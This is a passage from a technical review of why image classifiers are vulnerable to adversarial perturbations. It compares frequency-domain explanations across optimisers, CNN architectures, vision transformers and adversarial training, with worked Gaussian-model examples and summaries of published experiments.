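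In the simulation, both methods fitted the data almost perfectly, but the adversarial loss was 14.6% higher after sign descent. That implies a weight of about 4.3 on the zigzag, nearly as large as the useful weight of 5 on the flat wave. Adam followed a similar path.

For deep networks, Ma and colleagues replace ‖w‖ with the Lipschitz constant, the most that a network's output can change per unit of change in its input. They computed an upper bound on it by multiplying each layer's bound. The result was lowest for SGD on all seven datasets, as the linear analysis suggests. But the bound is loose and does not track robustness closely. On CIFAR-100 it was only about 3% higher for the adaptive methods than for SGD, although their accuracy under perturbation was 8 to 10 points lower.

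#### Dispensable frequencies can still be informative

The optimiser results show that training affects vulnerability, but they do not show that the extra weight is useless. A frequency may still predict the class even if removing it leaves accuracy unchanged, as Yin and colleagues' filtering experiments on ImageNet showed.

The three-pixel model leaves this possibility out because its unused wave has exactly zero variance. Real high frequencies have a little variance, so gradient descent learns to use them, but slowly. With the variances of 100 and 0.01 from the worked example, the second weight would take about 10,000 times as many steps to learn as the first. Adaptive methods such as Adam reduce this delay, so Adam-trained networks might be more sensitive at high frequencies because they have learned informative weights that SGD-trained networks have not yet learned. If the evidence at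 those frequencies is redundant, the extra weights would hardly change accuracy.

The relabelling experiment could help decide between these readings. If Adam's extra weight is useless, a new network should learn less from perturbations made with an Adam network than from perturbations of the same size made with an SGD network.

### When the best classifier is known

Several explanations of adversarial examples generalise boundary tilting to curved data by treating natural images as a thin, curved sheet, or manifold, in the space of all possible images. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018), in *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, emphasise the number of directions that lead off the manifold. A network can classify points on the manifold correctly but misclassify points near it, and more of these directions give an attacker more ways to reach the misclassified points. *The Dimpled Manifold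 Model* starts from the observation that decision boundaries must pass very close to the images, and notes that Tanay and Griffin analysed only the linear case.

Richardson and Weiss could test whether such closeness is necessary because they knew the most accurate classifier for their artificial faces and digits. Each Gaussian in their face mixtures varies substantially along only ten directions and has a standard deviation of 0.01 in all the others, so nearly every direction is off the manifold. Yet the most accurate classifier is robust. As the off-manifold variance goes to zero, it assigns each image to the nearer manifold. If the manifolds of the two classes are at least a distance d apart, no perturbation shorter than d/2 can change the answer, however many dimensions the images have. Having many low-variance directions therefore does not by itself make vulnerability inevitable.

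The CNNs trained on these images were vulnerable whatever their width, depth or length of training, even though a network could classify the images accurately without being vulnerable. This is strong evidence that the Gaussian account is not a complete explanation, and it is consistent with training leaving the weight on low-variance directions unconstrained.

However, a linear support vector machine trained on the smiling faces was even more fragile than the CNN. An average perturbation of 0.58 was enough to fool it, compared with 0.86 for the CNN. Richardson and Weiss explain that a linear classifier cannot represent the optimal rule, which is non-linear. The best linear rule may have to rely on low-variance directions that a better rule would not need. If convolutional networks also find the optimal rule hard to learn, some of the weight they put on low-variance directions could instead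 be informative for the rule they learn.

Their simplest example makes this reading less likely. Each class consists of a single photograph of a face plus random noise of equal variance in all 49,152 dimensions. The optimal rule is linear and very robust, since its boundary lies halfway between the two faces. A CNN trained on this task was again vulnerable.

High accuracy can leave a classifier's weight along a direction practically unconstrained even when the data vary in that direction, as long as the noise is small compared with the gap between the classes. Suppose each class mean lies 10 units from the midpoint and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 in every direction. Suppose also that a linear classifier has a weight of 1 along the line between the means and a weight of 20 along a perpendicular direction, which carries no information about the class. The mean score is then 10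 with a standard deviation of about 2, so the mean is five standard deviations from the boundary and errors are rarer than one in a million. But the weight of 20 has reduced the distance from each mean to the boundary from 10 to about 0.5.

Richardson and Weiss repeated the comparison on real photographs, where the optimal rule is unknown. As on the artificial data, support vector machines with a radial kernel needed larger perturbations than CNNs did for pairs of CIFAR-10 classes, but they were 7% less accurate on average. The CNNs may therefore have been fragile because they used fine information that the support vector machines did not use, because training left some of their weight unconstrained, or both.

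## How much of the sensitivity comes from the architecture?

The Gaussian rule depends only on the class means and the covariance. If we describe every image in a new set of perpendicular axes, its weights, Σ⁻¹μ, rotate with the data, and its accuracy and margins stay the same. A convolutional network lacks this symmetry because its filters combine neighbouring pixels, and the new axes don't preserve which values are neighbours. The Gaussian account therefore can't explain any change in a network's behaviour when the axes change, or any difference between two architectures on the same data.

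### A task that one direction solves

Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Anisotropy Directions*, built a very simple test of this. Each artificial image is

x = εyv + w,

where y is the label (+1 or −1), v is a direction of length one, and w is Gaussian noise with variance σ² in every direction perpendicular to v and none along v. (Here ε is the size of the useful signal, not an attacker's budget.)

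This is an extreme case of two stretched Gaussian clouds. Within a class, the images don't vary along v, so Σ has an eigenvalue of zero in that direction. If we replace the zero with a small variance s², then for every v the Gaussian rule puts a weight of ε/s² on v and none on any other direction, and its accuracy approaches 100% as s shrinks.

The main experiment used images of 32 by 32 pixels, with ε = 1 and σ = 3, so the noise in a typical image was about 96 units long and the useful part was 1 unit long. A classifier had to find v from 10,000 examples. Logistic regression, a linear classifier, classified new images perfectly at every noise level tested.

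Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues then set v to each wave of the Fourier transform in turn and trained four convolutional networks: LeNet (a small early design), VGG, ResNet-18 and DenseNet-121. All except LeNet classified nearly 100% of the training images correctly. But on new images, even DenseNet-121 succeeded for only a few waves. For the other waves, the networks had memorised the noise. Without noise, every network except LeNet did well on all waves, and accuracy fell as the noise grew.

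Even when a direction has low variance and separates the classes perfectly, a deep network may put too little weight on it to classify new images correctly.

### Two effects of pooling

Much of this pattern comes from pooling layers, which shrink a network's internal image by replacing each group of neighbouring values with their average or maximum. When Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues removed the pooling layers, accuracy became similar across frequencies. It also improved, even though the networks now had more capacity to memorise.

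One effect of pooling is aliasing. A row of D/S values can represent fewer frequencies than a row of D values, so pooling by a factor S maps S different waves onto the same output wave. If one of them contains the class signal, the noise in the others lands on top of it. Write m̂[ℓ] for the response of the averaging step to frequency ℓ, and M = D/S for the number of values that remain. The signal-to-noise ratio after pooling is then ε/σ times γ(ℓ), where

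γ²(ℓ) = |m̂[ℓ]|² / Σₖ |m̂[ℓ + kM]|², with k running from 1 to S − 1.

(The printed theorem has an extra factor of S in the numerator. The proof applies pooling's scaling factor of 1/√S to the noise but not to the signal. Applied to both, it cancels.)

For example, take a row of 32 pixels and average them in pairs. Averaging reduces a wave with k cycles by a factor of cos(πk/32), and pooling makes it indistinguishable from a wave with 16 − k cycles. This gives γ = cot(πk/32), and the best possible accuracy is Φ(γε/σ). With ε = 1 and σ = 3:

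| Cycles per row | γ | Best accuracy after pooling | Squared response of the averaging step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.2 | Over 99.9% | 0.99 |
| 4 | 2.4 | 79% | 0.85 |
| 8 | 1.0 | 63% | 0.50 |
| 12 | 0.41 | 55% | 0.15 |
| 15 | 0.10 | 51% | 0.01 |

A real network can avoid this loss, because the convolutional layers before the pooling layer can learn to filter out the interfering wave. But pooling also affects how fast they learn. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues analysed a linear model with an adjustable filter before the pooling step. In this model, the best achievable accuracy is the same for every frequency, but the curvature of the loss varies. Along the filter weight for the useful wave, the signal contributes curvature proportional to ε²m²[ℓ], where m[ℓ] is the pooling response, while the noise contributes at most σ² times the largest m². The largest curvature limits the learning rate,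 so a wave with a small response takes many more steps to learn. According to the last column of the table, a wave with 15 cycles would take about a hundred times as long as one with a single cycle. Meanwhile, the network can fit its training images by memorising noise.

### Ranking directions before training

Fourier waves were convenient axes, but others may describe an architecture's behaviour better. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues define an architecture's neural anisotropy directions (NADs) as a set of perpendicular directions, ranked by how readily the network separates data along them. Training on random directions would not reveal this ranking, because networks reach about the same accuracy on most random directions.

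They estimate NADs from untrained networks instead, without any data. They draw many sets of random starting weights θ, compute the gradient of the output f with respect to the input for each, and find the principal components of these gradients. The NADs are thus the eigenvectors of

G = E[∇ₓf (∇ₓf)ᵀ],

in order of decreasing eigenvalue. The number vᵀGv is the average squared weight that an untrained network has on direction v. If it is small, few random networks respond much to v. For instance, if the average is 0.01, at most 1% of them can have a squared weight of 1 or more. A network that needs a large weight on v must then travel far from its starting point to get it.

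For logistic regression and a fully connected network with one hidden layer, G is a multiple of the identity matrix, so no direction has an advantage. A deeper fully connected network also passed the artificial test for every direction. In the linear model of pooling, the eigenvalues of G are proportional to m², so they rank the directions in the same order as the learning speeds above.

For convolutional networks, the ranking does not simply run from low to high frequency. The first NADs of ResNet-18 appear as a series of separate spikes in the Fourier plane, and those of DenseNet-121 also mix the order of frequencies. When v was a NAD, test accuracy fell steadily from the first NAD to the last, but it had not fallen steadily as frequency increased. The drop was steepest for ResNet-18 and DenseNet-121, which do best on ordinary photographs. More data reduced the drop, and with enough examples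 ResNet-18 classified new images perfectly for any direction.

In *What can linearized neural networks actually say about generalization?*, Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2021) derived the ranking in a second way. They approximated each network near its starting weights with a model that is linear in the weights, and calculated how well this model is suited to each linear task. Real convolutional networks performed much better than the approximation, but the order of difficulty of the tasks was the same.

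### Real images in unfavourable axes

Two experiments in *Neural Anisotropy Directions* show that the ranking also matters for photographs. In one, the researchers added a class marker to every CIFAR-10 training image by replacing the image's content along a chosen pair of NADs with a small signed value (magnitude 0.05) that depended on the class. They tested a ResNet-18 on unmarked images. When the marker was on the first NADs, test accuracy was very low because the network had learned the marker and ignored most of the real features. When it was on the last NADs, the network learned the real features and was almost as accurate as usual.

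The marker has no variance within a class, so the Gaussian rule would put all its weight on the marker, wherever it lay. The network did so only when the architecture made the marker easy to learn.

In the other experiment, they reversed the order of each CIFAR-10 image's coefficients in the NAD basis, in both the training and test sets. This changes the axes without removing information. The networks still fitted the training images almost perfectly, but their test accuracy dropped sharply. In the related experiment from the previous section, which reversed DCT coefficients, the margins largely moved with the data. The training data therefore determines much of where a network is sensitive, but standard convolutional networks learn well from photographs partly because the useful features lie along early NADs.

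### From accuracy to margins

These experiments measured accuracy on new images, not adversarial perturbations. Ortiz-Jimenez, Modas and colleagues came closer to measuring such perturbations in *A neural anisotropic view of underspecification in deep learning* (2021), where they measured the position of the decision boundary. Their artificial images had two channels, each with a signal along its own direction. The signal had size 1 in the first channel and 0.5 in the second, and either channel alone was enough to classify every image.

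The most robust boundary uses both channels and lies √(1² + 0.5²) ≈ 1.12 from each class mean. A boundary that uses only the second channel lies 0.5 away. ResNet-18 came close to the most robust boundary when both useful directions were early NADs. When one of them was a late NAD, the network often did not use that direction, even if it contained the stronger signal. Choosing different axes for the same data could therefore more than halve the distance an attacker had to cover. A fully connected network's boundary hardly changed with the axes.

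The same paper added a grey channel with a linear class signal to a two-class version of CIFAR-10. The fully connected network always used the added signal. LeNet and ResNet-18 used it only if it lay on an early NAD, and otherwise relied on the photographs, even though this made them less accurate. Neither experiment tested attacks on networks trained on ordinary photographs, so the evidence linking NADs to real adversarial perturbations is still indirect.

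Movahedi, Orvieto and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2024), in *Geometric Inductive Biases of Deep Networks*, extended the idea to curved boundaries and to a vision transformer. They asked how G, the average squared sensitivity of a network, changes during training. Their conjecture is that the change at the start is proportional to

G S G,

where S is the covariance of the training data. They prove versions of this for a wide fully connected network, where G is close to the identity and the change follows S alone, and for a simple linear convolutional network with pooling. In experiments on CIFAR-10 images of animals and other objects, the sensitivity of LeNet, ResNet-18 and the transformer came to resemble GSG early in training.

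For the Gaussian account, this means that training first changes a network's sensitivity where the data vary a lot, and hardly changes it where they vary little. The theorems don't determine whether training raises or lowers sensitivity. In the paper's simplest example, linear regression, training lowers it, and the random starting weights last longest along low-variance directions, as in the previous section's three-pixel model. Any unconstrained weight along those directions should therefore still have the pattern the architecture gave it at the start. This is an inference from the conjecture, which Movahedi and colleagues did not test with attacks.

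Movahedi and colleagues tested generalisation by relabelling CIFAR-10 images according to their position along a single direction. Test accuracy was lower for directions with smaller eigenvalues in GSG. This held for the transformer too, so transformers also learn some directions more easily than others. But an eigenvalue can be small because the data vary little along that direction, not only because of the architecture. They also left out the normalisation layers that ordinary ResNets and transformers contain.

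### Short filters and high frequencies

*Local Convolutions Cause an Implicit Bias towards High Frequency Adversarial Examples* (Ortega Caro, Ju and colleagues, 2020) directly links the architecture to the frequency spectra of perturbations. Its argument starts from the uncertainty principle of Fourier analysis, under which a filter confined to a few pixels cannot also be confined to a narrow band of frequencies. A one-pixel filter responds equally to all frequencies, so half its energy lies in the upper half of the range. With two neighbouring pixels, at least 18% of the energy must lie in that half, and with three, at least 5%. A filter as wide as the image can respond to a single frequency.

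The principle alone does not favour high frequencies. A short filter can't isolate a narrow high band any more than a narrow low one, and the best three-pixel low-pass filter has 95% of its energy in the lower half of the frequencies. Ortega Caro and colleagues state a theorem that shorter filters concentrate a whole stack of layers at high frequencies, but one step of the proof fails. It limits the stack's low-frequency share to the product of the layers' shares. For two copies of that three-pixel filter, the limit would be 90%, but the actual share is 99.4%, because stacking multiplies the responses and so suppresses the weaker frequencies further. The case for the explanation therefore depends on the experiments.

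These compare four kinds of network on CIFAR-10:

- Fully connected networks, in which every unit sees every pixel.
- Full-width convolutional networks, with filters as wide as the image.
- Locally connected networks, with short filters that have separate weights at each position.
- Short-filter convolutional networks, which use the same short filters everywhere, as ordinary CNNs do.

Ortega Caro and colleagues trained linear and non-linear versions with one or three hidden layers, attacked them with PGD, and averaged the spectra of the perturbations. With full-width convolution, the spectra were concentrated on a few waves. This agrees with an earlier theorem by Gunasekar and colleagues on linear networks. In a linear network, the weight on a wave is the product of the layers' responses to it, so a wave that starts with more weight gains weight faster than the others. Perturbations of the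 short-filter networks had much more energy at high frequencies, especially when the networks were deeper. Perturbations of the locally connected networks, whose short filters differ between positions, had less, so short filters produce the effect only when they are the same at every position.

The linear versions are the most informative because they all compute a weighted sum of pixels for each class and reached similar test accuracy (35% to 41%). The most accurate linear rule for given data is the same whatever the architecture, so the differences between the spectra must come from how gradient descent finds the weights in each design.

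A further experiment tested which information each design learns. The researchers added a hidden class-specific pattern to the training and test images, in a low, middle or high band of frequencies. They made it a thousand times weaker in the high band than in the low one, to match the natural strength of the images there. The linear networks with three hidden layers reached these accuracies:

| Network | Pattern in low band | Pattern in middle band | Pattern in high band |
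|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 100.0% | 46.4% | 41.2% |
| Full-width convolution | 100.0% | 39.8% | 41.0% |
| Locally connected | 100.0% | 47.4% | 54.7% |
| Short-filter convolution | 100.0% | 94.2% | 98.5% |

The hidden pattern is a small class difference along directions in which images vary little, just as the Gaussian account describes. The most accurate linear rule would use the pattern in every frequency band, but only the short-filter network came close to this at middle and high frequencies. Some of the weight CNNs put on high frequencies can therefore be informative and still depend on the architecture, since other designs fail to learn the same information.

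The data matter as well. Results on CIFAR-100 were like those on CIFAR-10, but on MNIST the perturbation spectra did not differ between designs. Ortega Caro and colleagues attribute this to the lack of useful high-frequency information in the digits. ImageNet is a harder case for their explanation. A three-pixel filter covers a much smaller part of a 224-pixel image than of a 32-pixel one, so the push towards high frequencies should be at least as strong. Yet in the measurements described earlier, ImageNet CNNs were most sensitive at low and middle frequencies. Pooling might explain some of the difference, because ImageNet networks shrink the image early, but so might the class information in the data.

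### Transformers compared with convolutional networks

A vision transformer cuts the image into square patches, turns each into a list of numbers, and combines information from all patches through attention layers instead of sliding filters across the image. If small shared filters cause the high-frequency bias, transformers should have less of it.

Ortega Caro and colleagues trained transformers with patches of 2, 4 and 8 pixels on CIFAR-10, and each reached about 80% accuracy. They compared these with a ResNet-18 whose training they stopped at a similar accuracy. Matching accuracy matters because they had also found that the perturbations that fool a ResNet-18 start out large and low-frequency, then become smaller and higher in frequency as training goes on. The perturbations that fooled each transformer had more low-frequency energy than those that fooled the ResNet-18. Smaller patches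 led to higher-frequency perturbations, as the argument about filter width suggests.

The transformers still had one convolution-like step, because they used the same weights to convert every patch to numbers. Giving each patch position its own weights moved the perturbations to still lower frequencies. The rest of the design stayed the same, so this is good evidence that weight sharing affects the frequencies of the perturbations.

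A larger comparison points the same way. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs*, attacked four CNNs and three transformers (ViT-B/16, Swin-B and DeiT-B), then blurred the adversarial images to different degrees. With only low frequencies left, the CNNs classified adversarial and clean CIFAR-10 images about equally well. As higher frequencies were restored, their accuracy on the adversarial images rose to about 40% and then fell to zero. The transformers were already 10 to 20 percentage points less accurate on adversarial images than on clean ones at low and middle frequencies. Chen and colleagues conclude that attacks work mainly through middle and high frequencies in CNNs and through low and middle ones in transformers. They found similar patterns on CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet.

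Their test blurs the image along with the perturbation, which complicates the comparison. If a network classifies few blurred clean images correctly, a low-frequency perturbation can't lower its accuracy much further. A transformer that classifies blurred images more accurately would show a larger gap even if it were no more sensitive to low frequencies. This may also be why the CNN results on CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet seem to conflict with those of Huang and colleagues, who added filtered perturbations to unfiltered images and found the low-frequency part more harmful.

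Image size could matter too. ViT-B/16 normally takes 224-pixel images, and in a CIFAR-10 picture enlarged to that size, even the finest original detail counts as low-frequency.

The contrast between transformers and CNNs is less clear on ImageNet. Krishnamachari and colleagues found a vision transformer more sensitive to high frequencies than several CNNs on that dataset, the reverse of the CIFAR-10 result. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) reports PGD perturbation spectra for a standardly trained ViT-B/16 on ImageNet. The spectra show that the model relies strongly on middle frequencies, and less on high frequencies than a standard network does on CIFAR-10. The paper doesn't compare the transformer with a CNN, but CNNs also shift from high frequencies on CIFAR-10 to lower ones on ImageNet, so the dataset seems to affect transformers too. The evidence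 that transformers have lower-frequency perturbations than CNNs is strong only for small images.

### Where a network is sensitive and how much

A network that puts less weight on high frequencies is not necessarily harder to fool. Ortega Caro and colleagues ran the same ℓ∞ attack, with a budget of 8/255, on 18 models ranging from linear classifiers to transformers. It succeeded on at least 99.7% of images for every model. Accuracy also fell to zero for both the CNNs and the transformers that Chen and colleagues tested. Because the attacks succeeded so often, we can't tell whether some of the models would have better resisted an attack with a smaller budget.

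A theoretical result suggests that the architecture may affect a network's total sensitivity much less than it affects which frequencies the network is sensitive to. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (2018) proves that, at initialisation, the effect of a small attack on common networks grows as √d, where d is the number of input values, almost regardless of the architecture. A linear classifier shows how √d growth can arise under an ℓ∞ budget. If its squared weights add up to one and are spread evenly over d pixels, each weight has size 1/√d. An attacker who changes every pixel by ε can then move the score by d × ε/√d = ε√d. Moving weight from high-frequency waves to low-frequency ones doesn't change the sum of squares, and the attack stays about as strong if the weight is still spread over many pixels.

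In the paper's experiments, the dependence on d persisted after ordinary training and disappeared only under strong regularisation. Away from the training images, the gradients also seemed to return to their initial pattern. This fits Movahedi and colleagues' conjecture that training hardly changes a network's sensitivity along directions where the data do not vary.

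## What does adversarial training do to sensitivity at each frequency?

If the Gaussian account is right, adversarial training should reduce a network's sensitivity first along low-variance directions, and therefore at high frequencies. Theorem 2 of Ilyas and colleagues makes this prediction exact for two Gaussian classes by giving the mean and covariance that a learner fits when an attacker perturbs every training input.

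### The covariance that a robust learner fits

As in Theorem 1, the attacker makes each input improbable under its own class by pushing it further from the class mean. Along each eigenvector of Σ, the attack multiplies the input's deviation from the mean by 1 + M. This doesn't move the class mean, so the learner still fits the true μ. But it increases the variance along the eigenvector from s to v = (1 + M)²s, and the learner fits v.

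The best attack has M = 1/(λv − 1), where λ is a single number shared by all directions, which falls as the attacker's budget grows. Substituting this M gives (v − 1/λ)² = sv, and the larger root of that equation is the theorem's formula:

v = s/2 + 1/λ + √(s/λ + s²/4).

When s is much smaller than 1/λ, v is close to 1/λ, however small s was. When s is much larger, v is about s + 2/λ, which is hardly a change in proportion. The weight on a direction is μᵢ divided by the variance, so it shrinks by the factor s/v. With 1/λ = 1:

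| Original variance s | Fitted variance v | Share of the weight that remains | Typical size of the training perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.11 | 0.9% | 0.95 |
| 0.1 | 1.37 | 7% | 0.85 |
| 1 | 2.62 | 38% | 0.62 |
| 10 | 11.9 | 84% | 0.29 |
| 100 | 102 | 98% | 0.10 |

(The last column is the root-mean-square shift along that direction, √v − √s.)

The worked example had variances of 100 and 0.01 and μ = (10, 0.2), so the last and first rows apply to it:

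| | Standard learner | Robust learner |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | (0.1, 20) | (0.098, 0.181) |
| Distance from a class mean to the boundary | 0.25 | 4.9 |
| The same, moving only along the first direction | 50 | 10.4 |
| The same, moving only along the second direction | 0.25 | 5.6 |
| Clean accuracy | 98.7% | 85.0% |
| Accuracy at ε = 0.5 | 1.3% | 82.4% |

The robust learner discards almost all the evidence in the second direction. A rule that ignored that direction would still have a clean accuracy of 84.1%. The best rule at ε = 0.5 has an accuracy of 83.0% under attack and puts even less weight on the second direction (0.042). Theorem 2's learner puts more weight there because it is trained on likelihood rather than classification error.

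The example only illustrates the formula. The theorem holds for budgets up to some unspecified ε₀, and its attacker has to stay within the budget on average over the data, not on every input. The difference between an average budget and a per-input budget disappears in high dimensions but not in two dimensions.

The table also shows that the robust rule is easier to fool along the first direction, where the distance to the boundary falls from 50 to 10.4. In the Gaussian model, this distance always falls along the direction of highest variance, unless all variances are equal. Robust training shrinks every weight, but it shrinks the weight on that direction least, so the total score at the class mean shrinks by a larger factor than that weight does. If images behaved the same way, adversarial training would make networks less robust at the lowest frequencies.

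Robust training also turns the weights towards the line between the class means, reducing the angle from 89° to 60° in the example. Ilyas and colleagues prove in their Theorem 3 that the worst-case angle shrinks. They give this as one reason the input gradients of adversarially trained networks look more like meaningful image structure than those of standard networks.

### Heat maps after noise and after attacks

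Yin and colleagues compared a standard CIFAR-10 network with one trained on adversarial perturbations and one trained on images with Gaussian noise added to every pixel. In the Gaussian model, adversarial training and noise training have nearly the same effect. Noise of variance ν adds ν to every eigenvalue of the covariance, so the most accurate rule for noisy data is (Σ + νI)⁻¹μ. Kumano's optimal rule under an ℓ2 attack has the same form, with τ in place of ν.

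The heat maps of the two networks were indeed similar. Both networks were far more robust than the standard network at high frequencies and somewhat less robust at the lowest ones. When Yin and colleagues added random noise of ℓ2 length 8, confined to the lowest 3 by 3 block of frequencies, the standard network's error rate was less than half that of either of the others. This agrees with the trade-off in the worked example. They found the same trade-off for noise training on ImageNet.

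Adversarial perturbations of the standard network were spread evenly over all frequencies, but those of the adversarially trained network were mostly low-frequency, with a spectrum like that of photographs. Yin and colleagues suggest that this shift may explain why the gradients of adversarially trained networks look meaningful, since low-frequency patterns are easier for people to interpret.

#### Fog and contrast

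The cost at low frequencies also appears under ordinary image corruptions. Yin and colleagues start from a finding by Ford and colleagues that adversarial training reduced accuracy under the severest contrast corruption from 85.66% to 55.29%. Fog and loss of contrast mainly alter low frequencies, while noise and blur mainly alter high ones. In their own tests, Yin and colleagues averaged accuracy over five levels of severity:

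| CIFAR-10 images | Standard | Adversarially trained | Trained on noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 96.3% | 87.3% | 93.7% |
| Shot noise | 67.7% | 82.8% | 92.3% |
| Glass blur | 56.8% | 80.2% | 80.5% |
| Fog | 90.0% | 72.6% | 71.9% |
| Contrast | 82.3% | 77.0% | 57.0% |
| Brightness | 94.9% | 87.1% | 92.4% |

These averages make the cost of adversarial training look smaller than Ford's figures do. The adversarially trained network was 9 points less accurate than the standard one even on clean images. Compared with its own clean accuracy, it lost 15 points to fog, against 6 for the standard network, but only 10 to contrast, against 14. Changes in brightness, about as low-frequency as a corruption can be, cost it almost nothing. (Ford's figures must come from different networks, because 85.66% at the severest level is higher than the standard network's average here.)

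Training on noise lowered accuracy much more, by 22 points on fog and 37 on contrast. The Gaussian model does not predict this. In that model, both kinds of training produce rules from the same family, and a rule that loses less clean accuracy is closer to the standard one. The noise-trained network kept more of its clean accuracy, so it should also have kept more of its robustness to contrast.

In another experiment, Yin and colleagues trained a network on random noise with the same average spectrum as fog. The network's heat map showed better robustness at low frequencies, but its accuracy on the most severe fog fell from 74.3% to 46.3%. Robustness to single low-frequency waves does not carry over to fog because fog has a structure that its average spectrum does not capture. Yin and colleagues add that photographs have most of their energy at low frequencies, so a network can learn to ignore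 high frequencies more easily than low ones.

### Margins grow where the attacker hardly moves

Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues measured margins in DCT blocks for networks adversarially trained with ℓ2 budgets of 2 on MNIST, 1 on CIFAR-10 and 3 on ImageNet. These networks had larger margins than standard networks on all three datasets, with the largest increases at high frequencies. On ImageNet, the standard network's high-frequency margin was already much larger than the training perturbations, so an attacker limited to those frequencies could not have reached the boundary.

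Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues also recorded the perturbations that the attack produced while a DenseNet-121 trained on CIFAR-10. Almost all of the perturbations' energy was at low frequencies throughout training, so the margins grew most along directions in which the attack hardly moved the images. They conclude that moving training images along some directions can make a network insensitive to other directions.

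A Gaussian model has no obvious way to produce this result, because it treats each eigenvector separately, apart from one shared number, and so has no clear means of passing an effect from low frequencies to high ones. In Theorem 2, a direction that the attacker leaves alone has M = 0 and keeps its full weight. A small perturbation can still have a large effect where s is tiny, but the theorem also implies that the attacker moves inputs furthest along low-variance directions. In the worked example, 99% of the perturbations' squared length lies along the second direction. Theorem 2 therefore implies high-frequency training perturbations, whereas Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues measured low-frequency ones.

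The mismatch comes from the theorem's attacker, who makes inputs improbable. The attack used in adversarial training makes the network misclassify them. Against a linear rule, such an attacker moves each input along the weights, by εwᵢ/‖w‖ in direction i, towards the other class. This shrinks the gap that the learner sees, so the learner fits

wᵢ = (μᵢ − εwᵢ/‖w‖)/σᵢ².

Solving for wᵢ gives Kumano's rule, wᵢ = μᵢ/(σᵢ² + τ), with τ = ε/‖w‖. This attacker can remove most of the weight on a direction by closing most of the gap μᵢ, which takes very little energy when the gap is tiny.

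By Field's rule, the slowest and fastest waves along a 32-pixel row of a CIFAR-10 image have variances in the ratio 256 to 1. If standard training gives the two waves equal weights, as the nearly even margins on CIFAR-10 suggest, and τ = 16 in units of the smaller variance, then adversarial training leaves the slow wave with 94% of its weight and the fast wave with 6%. The margin grows by a factor 16 times as large along the fast wave as along the slow wave, although the training perturbations have 256 times less energy along the fast wave. The Gaussian model can therefore reproduce both measurements even if perturbations in one direction have no effect on the weights in another. It also fits the absence of high-frequency perturbations early in training, because gradient descent learns high-variance directions first and the attack perturbs the directions with the largest weights most.

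#### Results that the Gaussian model does not reproduce

Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues found that adversarial training also increased margins at low frequencies. In the Gaussian model, it has to reduce the margin along the direction of highest variance. Only the heat maps show such a loss, and only at the very lowest frequencies, which the DCT blocks combine with many others. One possible explanation for the difference is that standard networks have unconstrained weight at all frequencies, and removing it can increase margins across the whole spectrum without lowering the score. The optimal Gaussian rule has no such weight.

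They support their own explanation with an artificial dataset in which either of two directions is enough to separate the classes. The classes alternate in bands along the first direction, with about five units between each point and the nearest boundary. A single straight boundary separates them along the second, but the gap between the classes is small. When the gap was below 0.2, the network used the alternating bands and almost ignored the second direction. When it was above 0.5, the network used only the straight boundary. A tiny shift of the training points along the second direction therefore removed the network's sensitivity along the first, which cannot happen in a Gaussian rule with a diagonal covariance. But the switch made this network less robust, since its new boundary was less than one unit away. The example shows that such effects between directions are possible, but it doesn't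 show that they explain what adversarial training does to photographs.

In another test, they took a trained ResNet-18, replaced 100 of its CIFAR-10 training images with minimally perturbed versions, and trained it a little further. The boundary moved far away from those 100 images along the original perturbations, but it changed much less around 1,000 unmodified images. Test accuracy stayed at 90%. A linear rule has the same weights for every input, so it could not change near only some images. A deep network's weight on a frequency is therefore an average over many local values.

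Finally, they adversarially trained networks on images with reversed DCT coefficients. The margins and the energy of the training perturbations also reversed, more clearly than the margins had after standard training on CIFAR-10. So the data largely determine which end of the spectrum a robust network is insensitive to. However, reversing the coefficients made the networks less robust. DenseNet-121's accuracy under attack fell from 54.9% to 42.3%, and VGG-19 and ResNet-18 lost about 15 points. With standard training, the reversal lowers DenseNet-121's clean accuracy by only 2 points.

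The reversal would not have changed a Gaussian classifier's robustness at all, because Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues adjusted the attack to keep even the limits on pixel values the same. They did not tune the training for the reversed images, which may account for some of the loss. Even so, convolutional networks seem to depend on favourable axes more for robustness than for accuracy. On MNIST, the reversal made little difference to either.

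### Does adversarial training always shift networks from high to low frequencies?

Maiya and colleagues object that the common description, in which adversarial training shifts a network's sensitivity from high frequencies to low ones, fits only CIFAR-10. There, both the largest gradients and the frequencies most vulnerable to single-frequency attacks moved from high to low. On TinyImageNet and ImageNet, the gradients were already concentrated in the low-to-middle range, and adversarial training only concentrated them further. Robustness improved at all frequencies, and their ranking from most to least vulnerable stayed roughly the same.

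The objection is sound, but it does not contradict the Gaussian account's prediction about adversarial training. The robust rule shrinks weights most where the variance is smallest, whatever the initial weights. A network that starts with more weight at low frequencies should therefore end up with an even larger share there, as Maiya and colleagues found. The larger growth of high-frequency margins on ImageNet is also consistent with the account. Maiya and colleagues' results do count against inferring from the network's state after adversarial training that the standard network's vulnerability was at high frequencies.

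Huang and colleagues ran their filtering test on adversarially trained networks too, again keeping only the lower half of the frequency range along each axis:

| Dataset | Standard, full images | Standard, filtered | Adversarially trained, full images | Adversarially trained, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 94.4% | 46.7% | 82.0% | 78.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 75.0% | 45.5% | 54.2% | 50.3% |
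| TinyImageNet | 60.5% | 18.4% | 46.6% | 32.2% |

Removing high frequencies barely changed the accuracy of the adversarially trained networks on the two CIFAR datasets. With only the lowest 8 by 8 frequencies left, the CIFAR-10 network still classified 57.8% of images correctly, compared with 17.9% for the standard network. On TinyImageNet, however, the adversarially trained network remained sensitive to high frequencies. It lost nearly a third of its accuracy when they were filtered out, and the high-frequency part of an attack still did it some harm.

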